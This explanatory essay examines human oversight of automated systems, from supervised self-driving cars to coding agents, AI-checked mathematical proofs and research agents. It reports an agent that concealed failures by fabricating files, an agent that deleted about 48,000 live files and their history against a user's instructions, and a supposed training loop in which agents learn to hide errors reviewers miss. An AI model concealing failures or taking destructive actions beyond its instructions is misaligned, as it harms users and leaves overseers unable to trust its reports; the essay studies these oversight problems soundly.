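Crash rates from supervised Teslas measure the car and driver together, so they don't show how safe the car would be on its own. They leave out every crash that the driver prevented and include those that happened because the driver was relying on the car. A low crash rate could come from excellent software or from alert drivers, and only excellent software would justify removing the driver.

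### Why the middle can be worse than either end

Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its driver corrects 95 of them, which leaves five crashes. An improved version makes 20 mistakes, but the driver, who now rarely has to act, corrects 14, which leaves six crashes. A third version that makes two mistakes would have at most two crashes, even with nobody watching.

In the earlier formula, the rate of uncaught errors is p(1 − d), the error rate times the share of errors the supervisor misses. Improving the machine reduces crashes only if p falls by a larger factor than the missed share rises. Here p fell by a factor of five, but the missed share rose by a factor of six, from 5% to 30%, so uncaught errors increased.

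The numbers are invented, and real supervised cars may not match them. The experiments show that people respond later and less reliably when they supervise, but they don't show that supervised cars crash more overall. A car that steers itself also avoids some mistakes a tired driver would make. The evidence does rule out the assumption that a better machine with the same supervisor must be safer. A company that makes this assumption may remove other protections, as Uber did.

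Partial automation works much better when the machine supervises the person. With automatic emergency braking, the driver stays alert and in practice by driving, while the machine monitors for a rare event without lapses in attention. Bainbridge's argument supports this division of work, and Volvo's simulations suggest that automatic emergency braking could have saved the woman in Tempe.

### Where office work differs

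Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to people who oversee AI agents. They cite programmers who have become "cognitively distant" from the code they must review, and recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Much of the problem is the same as in cockpits, especially the loss of practice. But supervising agents in an office is sometimes easier and sometimes harder than supervising a car.

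Office workers usually have more time to step in than drivers and pilots do. A clerk who finds a strange invoice can hold the payment until tomorrow and spend an hour reading the file, much as the manual operators Bainbridge described took half an hour to get a feel for the plant. But the firm has to design its payment process to allow that delay.

Errors are also still common in much office work. A reviewer who finds a mistake in one document out of ten has a steady reason to pay attention. That reason weakens as agents improve and errors become rarer, so a catch rate measured with this year's agent may overstate the rate for next year's.

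It is harder to know what counts as a mistake in an office than in a car. Everyone agrees that a car should reach the passenger's chosen destination without hitting anything, but two people may disagree about whether the supplier accounts are in order. Waymo's remote workers are asked a specific question about a scene they can see, while the clerk may have to notice the question without being asked.

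Firms will also struggle to gather evidence like Waymo's. Crashes are visible, police record many of them, and researchers can calculate crash rates per mile. A wrongly merged supplier account may go unnoticed for a year, and no public record shows how often human clerks make the same mistake. Waymo's fleet also does one kind of task, while two firms may give the same agent different work, so a good record at one firm is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform at the other.

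## Software agents that plan and write code

Programming is the office work that agents do most, and it ought to be easier to oversee than most other office work. It leaves much better records than paying suppliers does. Version-control software logs every change and can undo most of them, and automated tests can show within seconds that something has broken.

### One session

Suppose the bookkeeper at the furniture maker wants a program that stops the firm from paying the same invoice twice. She types the request into a coding agent in one sentence. The agent reads the firm's payment software and proposes to hold any invoice whose supplier and amount match one already paid, show a warning on the payments screen, and write tests for the new code. She approves the plan.

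The agent then makes tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a file, change one or run a command. It asks her permission before each change or command, and she clicks "approve" about 20 times in all. The agent writes tests that feed in two invoices with the same supplier and amount and check that the program holds the second. When one test fails, the agent finds and fixes a typing error, and all the tests pass. Finally, a programmer reads the changed lines and adds them to the live software.

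A month later, the program holds an invoice from the timber merchant as a duplicate, because the firm buys £1,200 of oak on a standing order every month. The bookkeeper knew about the standing orders but didn't think to mention them. The agent made a planning mistake when it decided what counts as a duplicate, though every execution decision after that was right. The tests passed because the agent had written them from the same mistaken definition. If the firm has 40 standing orders, code that follows this plan flawlessly will wrongly hold all 40 invoices every month.

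People had chances to prevent this when the bookkeeper approved the plan, when she approved each action, and when the programmer reviewed the result.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each.

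A language model produced these figures by reading each transcript, listing the decisions that seemed meaningful, labelling each one as planning or execution, and crediting it to the person or to Claude. The percentages count every decision equally, so a person can make most of the planning decisions and still leave the most important one to the agent. For example, the bookkeeper might get credit for wanting to stop double payments and for choosing where the warning appears, while the agent gets credit only for deciding what counts as a duplicate. It is also unclear who should get credit when an agent proposes an approach and the person agrees to it.

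The classifier also rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can list exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

Each prompt from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Much of the gap comes from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

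Sessions whose users had more expertise also succeeded more often. A session counts as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
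| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes from moving past the novice stage, and deep expertise adds only a little more. Knowing how to program makes a fairly small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

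These are correlations from the vendor's own data, although the success rates compare people doing similar work in the same month. The classifier also judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so someone who asks for tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence that verified success requires. This overlap is less of a problem for partial success, where novices also did worse. Anthropic could not see whether people went on to use the code.

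The study also excludes sessions that ran without a person typing, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. The 70% figure therefore covers only sessions where a person was there to plan. It supports the premise of the exoskeleton framing, that workers supply direction, but it can't show what the agent would have achieved alone.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks for permission by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%.

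Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Many people therefore seem to move from being in the loop to on the loop, which Anthropic sees as a change of strategy and not necessarily a loss of oversight.

That may be right, but the two figures don't show whether oversight got better. To judge that, we would need to know what share of the agent's errors users caught, and nobody knows how many errors there were. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This isn't necessarily neglect, since most turns last under a minute and may contain nothing worth correcting. Interruptions could have risen because experienced users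 attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. New users also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action when the agent asks. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent more from the start.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came when the person had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these shares hold at every level of experience, new users correct the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. Both rates are low, and the increase has to make up for all the individual actions that experienced users no longer check.

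Asking users to approve a coding agent's actions may provide little protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests probably deserve approval, so this doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Drivers supervising a reliable self-driving car have a similar problem, but users of a coding agent also have to keep clicking, which can make them feel more careful than they are.

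Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. Anthropic would rather judge whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That standard is more sensible but harder to enforce, because usage logs show when a user interrupted the agent but not whether the user was paying attention the rest of the time.

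Human involvement also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The best sign that less intervention can work comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude Code was improving throughout, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to fix. The comparison can't show what the success rate would have been if they had kept intervening as often as before.

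### Finding an agent's mistakes

Unlike usage data, an experiment with known errors can show what share of errors people catch. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and doesn't mainly write code, but it works much like a coding agent. It proposes a plan, lists its actions with screenshots, asks before doing anything irreversible and summarises the result.

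In the first study, people used the agent for three tasks and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. They still got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether an annual aquarium pass would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

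The participants found the agent's record of its work long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter versions. This time people judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

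People did worst with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on how the agent had worked. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. As with the duplicate invoice, a sensible sequence of steps can contain a bad assumption or a badly executed search. Each display came with different questions, so the difficulty of the questions may explain some of the gap. People also spent the longest on the checklist, about nine minutes for each wrong answer.

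In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues publish imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. The new display scored higher only because people using it rejected no right answers, while people using the old one rejected two. People found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Its column of green ticks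 may have reassured them, though the ticks recorded the agent's own assessment of what it had done.

People may judge an agent's answers better than these participants did when they know the agent well and care about the work. They may also do worse, because the participants knew their job was to judge the answers. Many redid the task in a browser, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life.

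### Wishes that nobody wrote down

Some of the trouble in the aquarium task came from details the task left open rather than from ordinary errors. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed each wanted to handle this differently, for instance by using the average price or only weekend prices. The agent also had to assume whether the family lived in Washington State, where residents pay less. On this task and a similar one about a children's museum, it took the easiest path through the website. It assumed the family weren't residents for the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box, and assumed they were for the museum, whose website listed every price on one page.

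A more capable agent would be better at finding the youth price, but somebody would still need to tell it where the family lives, even if it made no mistakes. People also can't always say what they want at the start. Several participants changed what they wanted after seeing the options, by adding dishes to an order or asking for a different format. One got five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough.

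Coding agents can stop to ask the user a question, and Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reports that 35% of its stops offer a choice between approaches and 13% clarify a vague request, so nearly half are about what the person wants. These questions work much like Waymo's requests to remote workers.

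The weakness is also the same, because an agent asks only about the choices it notices. The agent in the aquarium task seldom asked about residency. An agent that asked about everything would be exhausting to use. Participants liked clarifying questions but wanted them all at once, and they valued a list of the assumptions behind a finished answer. For the bookkeeper, a one-line note such as "assumes no supplier charges the same amount twice" would probably have been more useful than 20 permission requests.

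### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays won't be enough because "oversight degrades the overseer". People cope with the volume of material by approving out of habit, and they become less familiar with the work, like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything fluent, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company treats approval as proof that the work was good. They also cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that learned which failures people notice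 could hide the others.

The argument is plausible, but much of it still needs testing. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed system. Some of their evidence of declining skill comes from programmers' own accounts, and some from work on other tasks, such as an experiment on brain activity during essay writing. None of this evidence shows whether the same people catch fewer of an agent's errors after a year of using it.

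They propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about actions that need judgement, and presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
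| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Nobody who gains from an approval is the person who gives it |

Planted errors look especially valuable because they would show a firm how often reviewers catch mistakes, which it needs to know to decide whether review is worth paying for. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate staff. Some of the other remedies conflict. Friction adds work to each decision, so a firm would need to cut the number of decisions before adding it.

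One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. But Claude Code's users clearly have adapted, by approving less and interrupting more. It is still unknown whether they catch more errors that way.

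According to Mitchell and colleagues, better explanations and logs would help, but they may not solve the problem because explanations can also increase misplaced trust. The Microsoft studies support this warning, since the improved display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers train AI systems to do reliably what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that different users want conflicting things, and that training on people's ratings builds in the raters' weaknesses. These are good reasons to keep asking for human input, but weaker reasons for people to monitor agents constantly. If an agent makes very few errors, a distracted reviewer may introduce more errors than they fix. Such an agent could work without being watched,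 though it would still need to ask people what they want.

### Checking the plan, the actions or the result

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the chance that they all succeed is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

If a coding agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of finishing a 50-step job without a mistake. To finish a ten-step job without a mistake 98% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Real coding agents do better than this because they often repair a mistake when a test fails.

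The plan adds a separate risk. If the plan is right with probability q, and each of n steps succeeds with probability s, then the chance that the job succeeds is

q × s^n

If the plan is right 80% of the time, the chance of success can't exceed 80%, even with perfect execution. If execution takes ten steps and each has a 98% chance of succeeding, the overall chance falls to about 65%. The next table shows what happens if a person catches and fixes 60% of the errors at each point where they check, without making any new ones.

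| Where the person checks | Checks per job | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 65% |
| The plan | 1 | 75% |
| Every action | 10 | 74% |
| The result | 1 | 86% |
| All three | 12 | 94% |

Checking the plan once raises the chance of success as much as checking ten individual actions, because the plan carries as much risk as all ten steps together. If approval fatigue cuts the share of bad actions that reviewers catch from 60% to 30%, the ten checks raise the chance of success only from 65% to 69%. If the plan were nearly always right, checking the actions would be better.

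Reviewing the result does best in the table because it can catch both kinds of error. In practice, though, the result may be thousands of lines of code, so the catch rate could be far below 60%. Review also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

Reviewing the plan takes little effort and happens before the agent can do any harm. It works best when the person knows something the agent doesn't, as the bookkeeper did about standing orders, and when the plan is specific enough to bring that knowledge to mind. "Hold any invoice that matches an earlier one on supplier and amount" might have reminded the bookkeeper of the standing orders, while "hold duplicate invoices" would not have. But the important choice may come up only after the agent starts work, as it did with the merged supplier records. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study in which taking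 part in planning did not help people judge when to trust an agent.

Human approval makes most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of customers' agents. If an agent asked for approval only for those, a person would see one request for every 125 actions, and approval fatigue would be much less likely. Such escalation depends on recognising which actions are dangerous.

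Destructive actions can be difficult to recognise. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's account, since deleted from Reddit, of giving Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock options. He told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone, and ten jobs went well. The last was to clear out an old test folder, which contained 614 items that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to his live files. The agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes.

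The developer's plan was sound, and a request to empty a test folder would have looked harmless to most people. Reviewing the result would have revealed the damage at once, but he still couldn't have recovered the files because the agent had also destroyed their stored history. A backup on another computer would have protected him better than any of the three checks.

### Bringing reviewers back

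Amazon is the best-documented case of an employer adding human review after failures, though the company disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro was involved in an interruption to a service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The Stack reports that AWS blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights, not the agent's autonomy. Even so, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Both explanations could be true, since broad access does more damage when nobody checks how an agent uses it.

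Several outages hit Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) describes a reported plan for senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule as already in force. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) adds that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but the reference disappeared before staff met to discuss the outages.

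NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon in which two people had to review each change to about 335 critical systems. This may explain part of the disagreement. If the rule covered all changes, whether or not engineers used AI, Amazon could deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring much more human review.

It is unclear how much a senior reviewer would have helped. In the outage that involved AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already making the decision, so a reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Long-serving staff are more likely to know such things, which is a good reason to choose them as reviewers. In another outage, which NDTV says led to 6.3 million lost orders, someone changed the live system without going through the formal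 approval process. Following that process might have prevented the outage.

Senior engineers' time is also scarce. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of American technology companies by New Relic. Managers rated AI-written code above their own staff's when they reviewed it, and most teams often released it without checking every line. Once in use, though, it caused nearly twice as many critical problems as human code that colleagues had reviewed. Some engineers said they spent up to a third of their week on repairs. New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits from the claim that review isn't enough. But its explanation is plausible, because reviewers see only the code, and many faults appear only when real users put a system under load.

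Other firms are moving away from human review. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford on one mid-sized company. As AI produced more of its code changes, the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. AI review can reduce the load on people, but an AI reviewer that sees only the code and its tests lacks, as the agent does, the information that the firm buys oak every month.

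GitLab, which sells software-development tools, advises firms to set a target success rate in advance and give an agent more freedom only after it has met that rate over enough cases. It warns that a checkpoint where people approve everything is worse than none, because it creates false confidence. The threshold has to match the harm at stake. Under the 3/k rule, an agent must make about 3,000 changes in a row without a serious failure to show that its rate of such failures is below one in 1,000.

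## Mathematics and AI research with little human guidance

Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A mathematical proof has to hold in every case, but a computer can check all of it if the author writes it in a formal language. This has let AI systems settle famous open problems while people read very little of the argument. AI research also depends on judgement that many people expected to stay human, but a machine can rarely check its results so completely.

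### Two results from Claude

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the zeros of a particular function, apart from some easy ones, all lie on one line in the complex plane. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude, the company's AI model.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives a timeline based on Alpöge's own note. He began in earnest on October 6 with existing methods, then tried several approaches. A combination of techniques led to the breakthrough on November 15, and a day later he had a proof of a more general version. Alpöge set the direction, and Claude proposed key ideas for fitting the techniques together. He doesn't fully understand some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent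 Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

People had given Claude even less direction in August, when it tried the same problem but instead found a smaller result about how many of the zeros lie on the line. According to TechSpot, they mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". People did more of the checking. Claude's output included a recommendation that a human number theorist validate the findings, and Anthropic had two of its mathematicians examine them while Claude and another employee prepared a version for a computer to check.

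Claude's other major result concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any method would need at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst puzzles, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, Anthropic refuted this in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In a 2^o(n) algorithm, the exponent becomes a vanishingly small fraction of n as puzzles get larger. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

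Anyone can check a proposed solution to one of these puzzles in moments. But solving any number of puzzles could not show that the algorithm stays fast on all of them, so the refutation needed a proof. OpenAI released its own refutation the same month, with a computer-checked proof.

### How a proof checker replaces a reader

A human referee checks that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. In Lean, a programming language, a small program called the kernel does this instead. The author writes the theorem as a precise statement and the proof as code, and the kernel checks that the code derives the statement from basic axioms without a gap.

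Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The statement would say that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof has to supply k, which is m + n, and justify 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) with a rule that Lean already accepts. If it supplied m × n instead, Lean's kernel would reject it. Alpöge's proof works the same way but has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

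The kernel catches close to 100% of invalid steps, and checking is fast. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the proof through several checkers, and Head Topics reports that one called nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 years of full-time work and would surely miss some errors. Another checker initially gave false alarms on five files because they hit a limit on computing steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

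Verifying the Riemann proof did not require trusting Alpöge or Claude, but a checker can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mathematicians also have formal proofs that two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof can't accept a false proof. According to Mint, the verifiers ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

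The main obstacle to checking proofs by computer used to be the work of writing them in Lean. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and people spent months verifying it. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year effort to translate it into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, working largely by itself. If translation becomes this fast, mathematicians may be able to check most new proofs by computer.

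### What was left for people

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid even when it proves the wrong statement. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, written before the checks finished, explains that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly and relied on no hidden assumptions.

Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that the verifiers could compare with the statement being proved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they used two independent comparison tools to rule out an easier restatement and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

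A theorem's statement is usually short enough for people to read, even when its proof isn't, so they can decide what counts as finished and let a machine check the steps. Few other jobs are this easy to divide between people and machines. Lean's developers originally built it to verify that software works as intended, but somebody first has to write down exactly what the software should do. Even if the furniture maker's program had been proved to meet its specification, it would have held the standing orders as duplicates unless the bookkeeper had mentioned them.

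People also have to understand the result. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says that no human understands it yet. This matters because mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere. The mathematician Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof that is correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

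That work has started. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods, and he confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared on November 25. At ten seconds a line, a person reading full-time could finish it in about five weeks, although understanding it would be much harder. AI doesn't always explain its results well. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford topologist Mohammed Abouzaid describing a nearly 100-page paper, which Alpöge wrote using Claude, as "so poorly written".

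STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own papers. For the 2027 conference, each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors and reviewers may use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November 2026, the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

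The rule puts a person back in the loop to explain the work rather than to guarantee that it is correct. That seems a sensible use of scarce human time if Lean can check the steps. But the rule may keep out correct results that nobody can explain yet. An author could also memorize a fluent script from an AI, so a video is weaker evidence of understanding than an interview.

### Research without a proof checker

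AI companies' research includes many tasks that no tool can check the way Lean checks proofs. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and OpenAI reports that the rate varies widely by kind of work. ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

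The last column of the table is an illustration. It assumes that every failure looks like finished work, and that a researcher catches 60% of failures and accepts every correct result.

| Task | Completed by the agent unaided | Share of accepted results that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% | 10% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 13% |
| Launching a training run | 35% | 43% |
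| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | 49% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% | 55% |

With a checker as good as Lean, every figure in the last column would be close to zero, no matter how often the agent failed. An unreliable agent can keep trying until a proof passes, but using the same approach for serving code would give the researcher more and more plausible failures to sort through.

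The assumption is harsh, since some failures are obvious, such as a program crashing. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) says that assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction. The success rates are also hard to compare over time, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

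OpenAI's researchers say that people supplied most of the ideas behind its recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who handled later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. People may overrate their own part in a conversation, so the human share was probably no larger than these accounts suggest.

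Researchers also said that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and that their output needs close review before anyone runs it at scale. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that use of agents grew across the stages of research between January and August, but that they were still rarely used for high-level planning. The data can't show whether agents planned badly or researchers preferred to do the planning themselves.

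The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and held them to the standard it expects of staff. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Newer models did no better against the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An article that meets four fifths of the requirements can save an editor a lot of time, but only if the editor can see what is missing.

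The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they would be unreliable reviewers. However, this is one organisation's work, judged by its own standard. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a smaller but deeper test. Researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars' worth of model use to answer them. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

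The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Unlike the models in Epoch's test, they found many of their own faults, and their automated self-reviews raised several of the problems that the experts later raised. But they responded mainly by adding caveats. A human supervisor would have been most useful on the first day, when someone needed to insist that the agents try a good idea on better data before abandoning it.

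Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. The team is also known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, though it recruited some collaborators who disagree.

### A reviewer who knows less than the system

An editor at Epoch or the author of an AI paper can judge an agent's work because they know the subject. Scalable oversight is the search for ways a person or a weaker AI can supervise a system that knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested some simple ones.

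In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 (an old OpenAI model), and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four.

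People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

Each person faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a rough catch rate of 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because the model was wrong a quarter of the time, people had to catch errors at more than three times the rate they rejected correct answers to improve on its accuracy. Their catch rate was only about twice as high.

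People were worse at spotting errors than even the 38% figure suggests. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model itself supported the correct answer. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong, but their overall score was not clearly better (73% versus 69%).

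More time and access to the internet didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also got GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That half scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

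An earlier experiment had produced better results, with people and a model together outperforming either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that participants probably benefited from knowing facts the model didn't. Someone can do well by answering the questions they know and leaving the rest to the model, without judging any of its arguments, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

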